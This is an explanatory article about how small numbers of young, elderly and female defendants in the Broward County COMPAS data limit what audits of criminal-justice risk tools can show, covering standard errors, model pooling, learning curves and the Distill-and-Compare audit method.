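# Scarce groups in criminal-justice audit data: what can be learned about young, elderly and female defendants

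## Who is scarce in the data used to audit risk tools?

A risk tool is a scoring system that estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested, to be reconvicted or to miss a court date. According to *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica, courts consult such scores at every stage of a criminal case, from setting bond amounts to deciding on release. An outside researcher or journalist audits a tool by comparing the scores people received with what the records show they did afterwards.

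Most audits rest on a few thousand court records from one place. Women, people in their late teens and people past retirement age make up a small part of those records, and some of these groups include only a few dozen people. The number of people in each group is the first limit on what an audit can establish about how a tool treats them.

The best-known case is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, which the private company Northpointe (now Equivant) developed. The software produces scores from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The company labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". A defendant awaiting trial gets at least three scores: one for committing any new crime, one for violence and one for failing to appear in court.

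Northpointe told ProPublica that the inputs to its formula include education and employment, but it does not publish the formula itself, which it calls proprietary. That rules out the most direct kind of audit, in which an outsider feeds the software invented defendants who differ only in age or sex and sees how the score changes. Tan, Caruana and colleagues point out in *Distill-and-Compare* (2018) that vendors seldom allow such tests or release the data they used to build their tools. The vendors' own studies are not a good alternative. A 2013 review of 19 American risk tools by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh found that most had only one or two validation studies, often run by the tool's developers.

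Auditors are left with public records, from which they can assemble audit data that include the tool's scores, some of each person's features and what happened later. Regardless of how many people are in each group, these data may describe a different population from the one the vendor used to build the tool, and they may lack some of the features that go into the score.

### How ProPublica built the Broward County file

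ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* studies Broward County, Florida, because it is a large jurisdiction that uses COMPAS in pretrial release decisions and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The county sheriff's office gave ProPublica the scores of all 18,610 people scored there in 2013 and 2014. Since the county uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to hold before trial, ProPublica discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people.

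The scores didn't come with records of who had reoffended, so the journalists downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, covering the period up to 1 April 2016, and added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state. They matched these sources by first name, last name and date of birth. Misspelt names and wrong dates produced some false matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, the journalists found an error rate of 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points.

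A person counted as a reoffender if police arrested and booked them on a new criminal charge within two years of the score. Traffic tickets, some municipal violations, arrests for missed hearings and charges for older crimes did not count. The two-year limit follows Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes the score as a prediction over two years.

The number of defendants ProPublica could use depended on the question. It put 10,314 into a survival model, which compares how long people go without a new offence and so can include people with a short follow-up. Counting right and wrong predictions required two years of information on each person, which ProPublica had for 7,214 people. It used 6,172 people for models that also took account of the original charge. The sample for violent reoffending had 4,020 people, of whom 652 had committed a new violent offence.

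FairLens' documentation page *COMPAS Recidivism* reproduces, as code, the rules that cut the data from 7,214 rows to 6,172. The code keeps a row only if the arrest falls within 30 days of the COMPAS screening, since otherwise the score may belong to a different case. It also drops rows with no matching case, rows with no valid score and rows where the charge is an ordinary traffic offence.

The two-year condition excludes people with less than two years of follow-up only if they have no new arrest. For example, the rows that FairLens prints include a woman who got her score on 30 June 2014, twenty-one months before the records end, and who is counted as a reoffender. Someone who got a score the same day and had no new arrest would have been dropped. This raises the recorded reoffending rate, which is about 45% in both versions of the file, so that figure can't be taken as the true two-year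 rate for Broward County. The problem matters less for comparisons between groups than for the overall rate.

Despite its flaws, the file became a standard benchmark for research on algorithmic fairness, and nobody has updated it since 2017, according to Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*. Much of what researchers believe about risk tools and small groups therefore comes from data on the same few thousand people, arrested in one county more than a decade ago.

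### A small share and a small number

Tan and colleagues audited COMPAS with this file and found that their model of actual reoffending and their model of the COMPAS scores differed for the youngest, oldest and female defendants. One explanation they offered was that these groups were scarce in the data. Only 3% of the people were aged 18 to 20, 0.5% were over 70, and 19% were female.

They worked with fewer than 7,000 records. If the file held about 6,900, the shares come to roughly 200 people aged 18 to 20, 35 people over 70 and 1,300 women. The estimate for women is consistent with the other versions of the data, which contain 1,395 women among 7,214 people and 1,175 among 6,172.

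Women are a minority in the file, but 1,300 people is a respectable sample by the standards of most social research, and an auditor can estimate their overall reoffending rate fairly closely. Thirty-five people are too few for almost any estimate. Matching errors also matter in a group that small. At an error rate of 3.75%, one or two of the 35 would have somebody else's criminal record attached to their score. A group's share of the file matters mainly when a model is fitted to everyone at once, because the majority dominates the fit. The number of people in the group limits the precision of estimates about that group alone. Doubling the number of men in the file, for example, would cut the female share to about 11% but would not change the precision of any statistic computed from women alone.

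The age counts need a correction that few users of the file mention. *Auditing the COMPAS Score*, a teaching notebook, shows the row of a man born in April 1947 who was 66 when he was scored in August 2013, but the age column lists him as 69. A woman in the rows from FairLens was 31 at her screening but is listed as 33. These ages fit the spring of 2016, when the journalists were finishing their work, not the day of the score. If the column works this way throughout, and if Tan and colleagues used it as published, a person with a recorded age of 18 was at most 17 when the county scored them, and most people who were 18 to 20 at the time appear as 20 to 23. The figure of 200 probably understates how many people were scored at ages 18 to 20, and some of the 35 over-70s were still in their late sixties when they were scored.

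Groups shrink quickly when an auditor divides them by more than one feature. The 1,175 women in the smaller file include 549 Black, 482 white, 82 Hispanic, 2 Asian and 2 Native American women, and 58 women of other races, according to Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example from a software package for fairness analysis. In the whole file, 1,347 people are under 25, 3,532 are between 25 and 45, and 1,293 are over 45, according to the package's documentation.

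We can roughly estimate the size of the smaller groups by assuming that age, sex and race are unrelated, which is not quite true. About 22% of the file is under 25, so there would be some 120 Black women and 18 Hispanic women in that age group. Of the 200 people aged 18 to 20, about 38 would be women. Of the 35 people over 70, about 7 would be women, and perhaps 3 of those would be Black. When the groups are also split by another feature, such as whether the charge was a felony, many combinations have no one in them.

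Coverage is the number of records that match a given combination of features, and a thin region is a part of the data with low coverage. People over 70 are a thin region on age alone, while women as a whole are not, though there are many thin regions among them.

### Why these groups are small

Most of the scarcity begins with arrests. The FBI's *Reported Crimes in the Nation Quick Stats* (2025) estimates that there were 7.5 million arrests in 2024, and that men made up 72.5% of the people arrested. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025) shows that women's share of adult arrests rose from 14% in 1980 to 27% in 2024, largely because arrests of men fell further than arrests of women.

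Young adults' share of arrests, by contrast, has fallen. Butts and Moreno (2025) calculated in *Minor Role IV*, using the FBI's figures by age, that people aged 18 to 24 accounted for 26% of arrests in 1995 and 16% in 2024. The share of people under 18, whom adult risk tools mostly do not cover, fell from 18% to 7% over the same period. People aged 25 and over made up the remaining 77% in 2024.

The FBI table *Arrests by Age, 2019* gives finer detail on age and covers 10,831 police agencies serving about 230 million people. People aged 18 to 20 made up 8% of arrests. People aged 65 and over made up 1.5%, or about 101,000 of 6.9 million arrests. San Quentin News' *Arrests of Elderly Americans on the Rise* reports a Marshall Project analysis which found that arrests in this older group rose by nearly 30% between 2000 and 2020, while arrests of everyone else declined. The older group still accounted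 for less than 2% of all arrests.

At the shares just given, a random sample of 6,900 arrests from the whole country would be expected to include about 1,900 women, 550 people aged 18 to 20 and 100 people aged 65 or over. Each count is higher than its counterpart in the Broward file, although part of the gap for the youngest group comes from the way the file records age, and the cutoff for the oldest group is 65 here rather than 70. But a hundred people aged 65 or over, with perhaps two or three dozen women among them, is still a small group. Police arrest few old people, so even a perfectly random sample of arrests will contain few of them.

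Women make up 19% of the people in the Broward County file, compared with 27% of arrests nationally. The FBI's national figure covers arrests of every kind, while the Broward file covers people whom the jail booked and the county then scored before trial. It is hard to tell from the published counts whether this accounts for the whole difference.

The remaining losses come from the size of the window and from the filters. The table below shows the file at each stage, from the sheriff's full list to the smallest version in common use. The numbers of women in the last two rows are actual counts. The other group figures are estimates that apply the shares of 19% and 0.5% to each total, assuming those shares held at every stage.

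| Stage | People | Women | Over 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored in 2013 and 2014 | 18,610 | about 3,500 | about 93 |
| Scored before trial | 11,757 | about 2,200 | about 59 |
| With two-year outcome | 7,214 | 1,395 | about 36 |
| With matching case details | 6,172 | 1,175 | about 31 |

The filters remove about two thirds of the people from the audit. They also remove a slightly larger share of women than of men (15.8% versus 14.1% in the last step). The filters are a secondary problem for the oldest group, because even if the journalists could have kept everyone the county scored in two years, they would have had fewer than a hundred people over 70. Some outcomes would still be missing, because a person who stays in jail has no chance to reoffend outside it.

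### What an audit measures

Auditors describe a tool's accuracy with several measures, each of which uses a different part of the data. In an invented example, a tool gives each of 100 people one of three predicted chances of reoffending, and two years later the records show what happened.

| Predicted chance | People | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (low) | 50 | 10 | 40 |
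| 40% (medium) | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 70% (high) | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 36 | 64 |

Calibration is how closely the predicted risk matches the observed rate among people given that prediction. Calibration is perfect here because 10 of the 50 low-risk people reoffended, which matches the predicted 20%, and the other rows also match.

The positive predictive value is the share of people rated high risk who reoffended. In the example it is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had rated high risk, which is 6 out of 64, or about 9%.

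The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. With 36 people in one column and 64 in the other, there are 2,304 pairs. The reoffender has the higher score in 1,292 of them, and the scores are tied in 700. Counting each tie as half gives (1,292 + 350) / 2,304, or 0.71. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the tool had predicted 40%, 60% and 90% for the same three rows, its AUC would still be 0.71, although it would then overstate everybody's risk.

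The measures can therefore disagree about the same group, as they do in the Broward data. In *Fairness by Gender*, Downey calculated them for the 7,214 people in the larger file, counting both medium and high scores as "high risk", as ProPublica had done. The false positive rate is almost the same for women and men (32.1% and 32.4%), and the AUC is close (0.69 and 0.71). But the positive predictive value is 51% for women and 64% for men, so women rated "high risk" were less likely to reoffend than men with the same rating.

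Arithmetic explains most of the gap. Write *p* for the share of a group that reoffends, *s* for the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates high, and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

positive predictive value = *s·p* / (*s·p* + *f*·(1 − *p*)).

*p* is 0.357 for women and 0.473 for men. Because *s* and *f* are nearly equal across the sexes, women, who reoffend less, must have the lower positive predictive value. An auditor who reported only false positive rates would find nothing wrong with the treatment of women in these data and would miss the large disparity in predictive values.

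For scarce groups, the number of people used to calculate each percentage is a more pressing concern. The 32.1% for women is based on the 897 women who did not reoffend, and the 51% on the 591 whom COMPAS rated medium or high. Those numbers are workable, but the racial comparison that made the dataset famous uses larger groups. ProPublica found false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, based on about 1,800 and 1,500 people respectively.

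The data include only 35 people over 70, and each measure is based on only some of them. Positive predictive value is based on the fewest, because it includes only people with high scores, which older people rarely get. In ProPublica's model, defendants over 45 were much less likely than those aged 25 to 45 to get a medium or high score, even with the same criminal history. If one in five of the over-70s had such a score, their positive predictive value would be based on seven people, and one rearrest more or less would change it by 14 percentage points.

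## Why does a model learn less where there are few people?

### How far chance can move a rate

If 4 of the 35 people over 70 in the Broward file reoffended within two years, their recorded rate would be 11%. One more arrest would make it 14%, and one fewer would make it 9%.

The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is roughly how far a recorded rate tends to fall from the underlying one. For a group of *n* people with a rate of *p*,

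standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For 1,300 women with a rate of 35%, the standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 1,300), or 1.3 percentage points. Two standard errors in each direction give a 95% interval of about 32% to 38%. If an auditor calculated such intervals for many samples, about 95% of them would contain the underlying rate.

For the 35 people over 70, the standard error is 5.4 points. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a margin of error, gives a range of 4.5% to 26% for the underlying rate. It works better for small groups with low rates than the shortcut of taking two standard errors in each direction, which would give 1% to 22%. So the underlying rate for older people could be anywhere from a tenth to more than half of the 45% recorded for the whole file.

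The simple formula fails when nobody in a group reoffended, because it gives a standard error of zero. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) compares no cases among three people with no cases among a hundred. Both rates are 0%, but only the larger group gives good reason to think the outcome is rare.

Sampling error matters for most audits, even though the 35 people are everyone over 70 who met ProPublica's conditions. These audits are meant to assess how a tool treats older people in general, including those it will score next year, and the 35 are a sample of that larger group. An auditor who only wanted to describe those 35 could ignore sampling error.

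Precision improves slowly as a group grows, because halving the standard error takes four times as many people. To estimate the rate for the over-70s as precisely as the rate for women, an auditor would need about 580 over-70s, almost 17 times the 35 in the file.

Small groups also tend to land at the top or bottom of any ranking by chance. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared 158 groups of intensive-care patients on an index that combines their death rate with how differently two models perform for them. Heart patients aged 80 and over had the highest value, but there were too few of them to confirm the result.

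### Following a few cases or ignoring them

A recorded rate uses only the group's own data, but an auditor usually fits one model to everyone. An outcome model, for example, predicts the recorded outcome from features such as age and prior arrests. Fitting it means choosing the version with the smallest total error over all the records. Where records are scarce, this can go wrong in two opposite ways.

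A flexible model can follow a small group's few cases so closely that its predictions change from sample to sample even when the underlying risk stays the same. A decision tree, for example, sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, and its prediction for each final group is the rate among the training records in that group. Suppose a tree puts the file's seven or so women over 70 in a group of their own, and their underlying rate of reoffending is 11%. In about 43% of samples, none of the seven would have reoffended, and the tree would predict a risk of 0%. In another 39%, one would have reoffended, and the prediction would be 14%. In the rest, it would be 29% or more.

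A rigid model, by contrast, has too few adjustable parts to represent the small group separately. Modellers often make models more rigid on purpose, using techniques called regularisation. Pruning a decision tree, for instance, merges its smallest groups into larger ones. O'Neill and Costello explain that this usually improves accuracy on new data but can replace a minority's pattern with the majority's.

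This can do harm when the small group follows a different pattern from the large one. In an invented example, a file contains 810 men and 190 women, and the model uses only the number of prior arrests. Half of the men and 60% of the women have few prior arrests.

| Prior arrests | Men's rate | Women's rate | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 35% | 25% | 33% |
| Many | 65% | 55% | 63% |

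The predictions are about 2 points too low for men and 8 points too high for women. Doubling the number of records with the same mix of people would not change these errors.

Now suppose that women with few priors reoffended at 35% and women with many priors at 65%, just like the men. The model would then be right for both sexes, even though women would still be a small minority and their overall rate would still be lower than men's (47% versus 50%) because a smaller share of them have many priors. Pooling does harm only when the relation between features and outcome differs between the groups.

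Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found a similar contrast in images. They further trained existing models on datasets of a fixed size, varying a group's share from 0% to 100%. A model for chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not the additional training included any. But a model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the additional training included none from that source.

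A group's scarcity in the original training data did not consistently predict whether adding its records would help. Alloula and colleagues argue that the benefit depended on how far apart the two groups were in the model's internal representation of the images. Their evidence comes from images and online comments, so it supports the general principle but doesn't show whether adding records would help for defendants.

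The Broward data has 35 records of people over 70, and these are the auditor's only direct evidence of whether that group follows the same pattern as everyone else.

### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) expresses a model's overall error as the average of its errors for each group, weighted by each group's share of the population. A group that makes up 0.5% of the file therefore contributes almost nothing to the overall error. If accuracy for people over 70 fell from 89% to 50%, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

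Even a 10-point drop in accuracy for women, who are 19% of the file, would lower overall accuracy by only 1.9 points. An ordinary test would not reliably detect a change that small. If an auditor set aside 1,400 records for testing and found an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error would be 1.2 points.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how unstable the predictions for individuals are. Two models can each be right about 70% of people but wrong about different people.

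Reporting accuracy separately for each group helps, but it can also mislead. If 11% of people over 70 reoffend, a model that predicts none of them will is right 89% of the time. That is higher than most models' accuracy on the whole dataset, even though this model can't tell which people over 70 are more likely to reoffend.

### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's expected error into three parts. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction from the available features. Bias is the error from the gap between that best prediction and the model's typical prediction over many training samples. Variance is the error from predictions varying around that typical prediction as the training sample changes.

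The split shows what pooling gains and loses for the over-70s. Suppose their underlying rate is 11% and the model uses no other features. The auditor could predict their risk from their own recorded rate or from the rate in the whole file. The parts of the average squared error for each prediction are as follows.

| Prediction for people over 70 | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
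| Their own recorded rate | 0.101 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.104 |
| The rate in the whole file (45%) | 0.101 | 0.113 | about 0 | 0.214 |

The over-70s' own rate is a much better choice here, even with 35 people, because the two rates are so far apart. Pooling with a much larger group generally gives a smaller error than using the small group's own rate if the two underlying rates differ by less than the small group's standard error, which is 5.4 points for the over-70s and 1.3 points for women. Pooling the over-70s with people in their sixties, whose rate is probably closer, may therefore be sensible. Pooling women with men is harder to defend, unless the other features in the model account for most of the 12-point gap between their recorded rates.

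Splitting the data completely also has drawbacks. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate model for each group, errors rose for both groups because neither model could learn from the other group's records.

The table also shows why error measures can look reassuring. Almost all of the 0.104 is noise, and only 0.003 is variance. That variance still corresponds to a typical error of 5.4 percentage points in the estimated risk of every person over 70.

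Collecting more records from the group reduces variance, and a more flexible model reduces bias. Noise falls only if someone records additional features that help to predict the outcome. An auditor who sees a higher error rate for one group may be wrong to assume that more records will fix it, because the cause could be bias or noise.

Chen and colleagues tested this on US census data by predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men and women in false negative rates (the share of high earners the model missed) shrank by 40% as the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. But their fitted curves implied that even with unlimited data, gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would remain. Using one method, they estimated the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Women were the smaller group but had the lower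 error rate, because few of them earned that much and their outcomes were easier to predict. A smaller group therefore doesn't always have a higher error rate, although estimates for it are less reliable.

### How a group's error falls as data grow

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes with the amount of training data. Rolf and colleagues propose one for each group, in which the error depends both on the group's own count and on the total:

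error for group *g* ≈ *a* / *n_g*^*p* + *b* / *n*^*q* + *c*.

Here *n_g* is the number of training records from the group and *n* is the total number of training records. The first term is the error that only more records from the group can reduce, and the second is the error that more records from anyone can reduce. The constant *c* is the error that no amount of similar data would remove. All the constants can differ between groups.

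If an auditor fits a separate model to each group, the second term disappears. If group membership is irrelevant to the outcome and the model is built on that assumption, the first term disappears, and a small group does as well as a large one. Most real cases lie in between. For example, two groups might share the same pattern except that one group's outcomes are higher by a fixed amount. All the records then help estimate the shared pattern, but only the group's own records help estimate the fixed amount.

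Rolf and colleagues fitted the curve to five datasets, none of them from courts. For skin images from patients aged 55 and over, almost all of the error depended on the number of these patients, with an exponent *p* of 0.20. Four times as many older patients would cut the error by about 24%, while adding images of younger patients would hardly help. In the census income data, the exponent for the number of women was only 0.018, so ten times as many women would reduce that term by 4%. The term for the total count fell much faster.

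A term with an exponent near zero hardly changes as the count grows, so the fit can't distinguish it from the constant *c*. The fit therefore doesn't show that women's own records matter little in data of this kind, which are more like court files than images are. Rolf and colleagues themselves warn that a range of values fits the data. Alloula and colleagues also tried curves of this form but found that small changes in the data altered them substantially, so they used straight lines instead.

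The curve holds only above some minimum group size. The lowest minimum in these fits was 50 people, so the curve doesn't cover the 35 people over 70 in the Broward data.

In the same experiments, telling the model which group each person belongs to can make errors rise more steeply when the group's share is small. Rolf and colleagues think this is because the model then has to estimate something specific to the group from very few records. Adding age or sex to an auditor's model lets it represent a different pattern for a group, but doesn't supply the data needed to estimate that pattern well.

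### Predictions that flip between samples

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), Cooper, Lee and colleagues measured instability directly in the COMPAS data. They set aside some people for testing and resampled the remaining records 101 times, at random with replacement. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each resample. Then they compared the 101 yes-or-no predictions for each person in the test set.

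Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of these models agree about a person. If *B*₀ models predict no reoffending and *B*₁ predict reoffending, out of *B* in total, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

This measure is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With 101 models, a value below 0.7 means that at least 19 of them disagree with the majority. About half of the people in the test set scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5. For that quarter, the prediction depended on which records happened to be in the training sample.

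Each group's error rates also varied widely between the individual models, so an auditor who trains only one or two may find a gap that another resample would shrink or reverse. When Cooper and colleagues combined many models and declined to predict for people whose predictions conflicted across models, the racial gap in false positive rates was only about 2 to 3 percentage points. They measured this gap in models they had trained themselves, so it doesn't contradict the much larger gap that ProPublica found in the COMPAS scores.

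The study doesn't test whether predictions flip more often for young, elderly or female defendants, as their small numbers might suggest. It divides the COMPAS data by race, not by age or sex, and self-consistency was almost identical across racial groups. In an older set of census income data, predictions were less stable for men, who were the majority. Whether a prediction flips depends on how close the estimated risk is to the cutoff, as well as on how scarce the data are. If the estimated risk for people over 70 moves between 5% and 26% from sample to sample, it never crosses the 50% cutoff, so their yes-or-no prediction has perfect self-consistency even though the risk estimate is very uncertain.

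Later work on criminal records is less alarming, although it addresses a somewhat different question. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied 17,542 releases from prisons in Catalonia, only 655 of which were of women. They built 78 scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. For a randomly chosen person in the test set, two of these systems agreed 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. Most of the disagreement was about people close to the cutoff.

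But Singh and Castillo trained all their models on the same records, whereas Cooper and colleagues changed the records each time. The agreement among the Catalan models therefore doesn't show how much they would all have changed with different training records. Those models also had to meet extra conditions, such as never lowering a person's score for an additional risk factor, and Singh and Castillo suggest that these conditions may have helped the models agree.

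Agreement between models doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about ranking language models, but it also reports on 61 models trained on the COMPAS data with different penalties for unequal error rates. All 61 predicted poorly for the same people, roughly a sixth of the dataset. Most of these people were under 45 with few prior offences, and all of them had reoffended.

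Moondra and colleagues describe this as a blind spot, but noise could produce the same result. If 35% of people with a certain record reoffend, a well-calibrated model gives each of them a 35% risk, which will look badly wrong for everyone who did reoffend. Those reoffenders aren't especially scarce in the file, so adding more of them may not help.

O'Neill and Costello look for errors by subgroup instead. They report that a decision tree and a neural network made predictions on the COMPAS data that contradicted the evidence for a substantial proportion of subgroups. Their standard requires one yes-or-no answer for everyone in a subgroup, so if exactly half of a large subgroup reoffended, either answer would fail. Some of the contradictions may therefore come from reducing a risk to a yes or a no rather than from a shortage of people.

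### An experiment with Hispanic women

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) ran the most direct test of scarcity in the Broward data. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, they developed a way to list the regions of a dataset that contain few examples, and then removed one group from the training data to see the effect.

A pattern, in their terms, fixes the values of some features and leaves the others open. "Hispanic and widowed" is a pattern that includes people of either sex and any age. A pattern is uncovered if its coverage is below a threshold the user chooses. Since every narrower version of an uncovered pattern is also uncovered, the researchers list only the broadest ones, which would become covered if the user dropped any one condition.

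They applied this to 6,889 people in the COMPAS data, using sex, four age bands, four racial groups and seven categories of marital status. These features have 224 possible combinations, so an even spread would put about 31 people in each. Every individual value met the threshold of 10 people, but there were 65 broadest uncovered patterns, of which 19 fixed two features, 23 fixed three and 23 fixed all four. For example, the data included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times. A model that followed those two cases would rate every widowed Hispanic person as high risk.

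A threshold of 10 people is low. If 5 out of 10 people reoffended, the 95% interval for their rate would be 24% to 76%, so a pattern can meet the threshold and still be of little use to an auditor. Asudeh and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of about 30 people, and advice from survey research to include 20 to 50 people from each minor subgroup. The number of people an audit needs depends on the size of the difference it has to detect.

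They trained a decision tree on the same four features. They chose Hispanic women as the test group because the data included 100 of them, few enough to remove without much effect on the size of the training set. They set aside 20 at random for testing, then trained the tree five times, on everyone else plus 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the remaining Hispanic women.

With no Hispanic women in the training data, the tree's accuracy for the 20 test cases was below 50%. It rose as the researchers added Hispanic women, and the improvement slowed once there were around 40 of them. Overall accuracy was 76% in all five versions. Hispanic women are about 1.5% of the file, so even a 25-point change in accuracy for them would move the overall figure by less than half a point.

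In a similar test, Asudeh and colleagues removed people of "other races" (those not recorded as Black, white or Hispanic) from the training data, one sex at a time. Accuracy was 39% for the women and 59% for the men. They think accuracy was higher for the men because the men were more like the rest of the training data. That would fit the earlier point that pooling harms only groups with a different pattern.

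These results deserve caution because the study itself tested few people. With 20 test cases, an accuracy of 50% has a 95% interval of 30% to 70%, and each person changes the accuracy by 5 percentage points. The comparison between the five versions is somewhat stronger than this interval suggests, because all five were tested on the same 20 women. But a test on 20 people can't confirm the researchers' suggestion that 40 training records are enough. If the tests for other races also used about 20 people each, the intervals would be roughly 22% to 61% for the women and 39% to 78% for the men, and chance could easily explain the difference.

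The outcome is also a problem, because Asudeh and colleagues labelled people as reoffenders using the number of prior offences on their record. The tree was therefore predicting what people had done before COMPAS scored them. Older people have had more time to build up a record, so age could push this prediction in the opposite direction from a forecast of new arrests. An auditor can't compare the 76% with the accuracy of COMPAS, or use the results for Hispanic women to judge how well a model would predict their behaviour over the next two years.

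## What did one audit of COMPAS find for teenagers, the over-70s and women?

Tan and colleagues found gaps for the youngest, oldest and female defendants. COMPAS may misjudge these groups, but the gaps could also come from the small number of records or from the way ProPublica built the file.

### How Distill-and-Compare works

In machine learning, "distillation" means training a simple model to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one. Tan and colleagues treat COMPAS as the complicated model and fit a mimic model to predict each person's score from the features in the file, minimising the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores. They then fit an outcome model to the same people and features to predict who reoffended.

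Both are additive models, in which each feature contributes its own amount to a sum:

prediction = *h*₀ + *h*₁(age) + *h*₂(sex) + *h*₃(number of priors) + …

The researchers can also add terms for pairs of features. They build each curve from many short decision trees, so the curve for age can bend or jump at any age. In the outcome model, the sum is the log-odds of reoffending, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the risk of reoffending. The log-odds are 0 for a risk of 50% and about 1 for 73%.

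This form lets an auditor subtract one model's curve from the other's:

gap at a given age = mimic curve at that age − outcome curve at that age.

If the mimic curve is at 0.5 and the outcome curve at 0.2 for a given age, people of that age get scores that imply odds of reoffending about 35% higher than their outcomes warrant, given their other recorded features. Two random forests would not produce curves that can be subtracted like this. The two curves also need to be on the same scale. COMPAS scores already rise in a roughly straight line with the log-odds of reoffending, so Tan and colleagues didn't have to transform them first.

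They tried the method on tools whose workings they partly knew. One was a simple published rule for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. The rule gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. With 126,457 stops and 40 features, the mimic model recovered those weights and gave the other features zero. In data from Chicago's police, it separated the eight features the police said they used from the eight they said they didn't. These are good results, but the COMPAS data are scarce and incomplete, while the New York data were plentiful and contained every input to the rule.

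### How certain are the curves?

Tan and colleagues refitted both models many times on different subsets of the records to see how much each curve depends on which people are included. In their example, they set aside 15% of the records for testing and repeatedly divide the rest into a training set (70% of all records) and a validation set (15%). They then repeat the whole procedure with a new test set. With these proportions, each training set would include about 25 of the 35 people over 70.

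They average the curve over the inner splits, measure how much these averages vary between the outer splits, and draw a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either way. They call this interval conservative, meaning it should overstate the uncertainty. I doubt that it does if they used the split in their example, because two samples that each contain 85% of the file have most people in common. For a simple average, the spread between such samples is only about 42% of the true standard error, and the published formula doesn't correct for this. The real intervals could be about twice as wide as those in the paper.

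The intervals are also pointwise, meaning each one holds for a single age, not for the curve as a whole. If the errors at the 63 ages from 18 to 80 were independent, the chance that at least one interval missed the true value would be 96%. Errors at neighbouring ages are in fact related, because the trees group those ages together, so a chance deviation is likely to cover several years and would look much like a real difference for "people over 70".

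### What the curves showed

The mimic and outcome curves nearly match for the number of prior offences, and for age between 20 and 70. At 18 and 19, the mimic curve shows low risk, although the outcome curve is at its highest. Above 70, the curves separate and their intervals don't overlap, though the outcome curve's interval is very wide. For sex, the curves point in opposite directions, with women's scores higher than their outcomes warrant and men's lower.

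The result for men follows from the result for women, because additive models usually centre each curve so that its average over the dataset is zero. If women are 19% of the dataset, any gap for them implies an opposite gap for men about a quarter as large.

The evidence for women is much stronger than for either age group. Among defendants with medium or high scores, Downey found that 51% of women and 64% of men reoffended. That gap is almost six standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation.

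The file contains too many reoffenders, but this probably doesn't explain the difference either. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, counted 998 people scored after 1 April 2014 whom ProPublica kept only because they had reoffended. Without them, the overall two-year reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. If they were spread evenly between the sexes, removing them would lower the two percentages to about 42% for women and 55% for men, leaving the gap unchanged.

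It is less clear that COMPAS adds risk for being a woman. In ProPublica's regression, women had about 25% higher odds of a medium or high score than men similar in age band, race, prior record, charge and later reoffending. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, repeated the regression on 5,759 people, leaving out anyone without two years of follow-up. They estimated that women's odds were 13% higher, with a 95% interval from 4% lower to 34% higher. They also warned that the regression treats age too crudely for its significance levels to be reliable.

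A formula that ignores sex could produce most of the gap if women reoffend less often than men with the same record. The vendor's published outline of the violence score lists age, age at first arrest and several scales built from the questionnaire, but not sex.

### Four explanations for the gaps

Tan and colleagues offer four possible explanations. One is scarcity, which could affect the audit data, the vendor's own development data or both. Another is that COMPAS has a simpler or more complex form than their outcome model. When they added pairs of features, they found strong interactions between very young age and sex, the degree of the charge, and length of stay. They suggest that if COMPAS can't represent such combinations, it may have to give all very young people a lower score.

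They also suggest that the vendor may have deliberately kept the scoring simple at extreme ages, where outcomes are hard to estimate. Finally, COMPAS may use features that are missing from the audit data and related to age or sex.

All of these explanations fit the same pair of curves, and Tan and colleagues say they can't identify the right one without further testing. Data on more people of the relevant ages would show whether a gap persists, but not whether it came from the formula or an unrecorded feature. Distinguishing between those two causes requires the formula or the missing answers.

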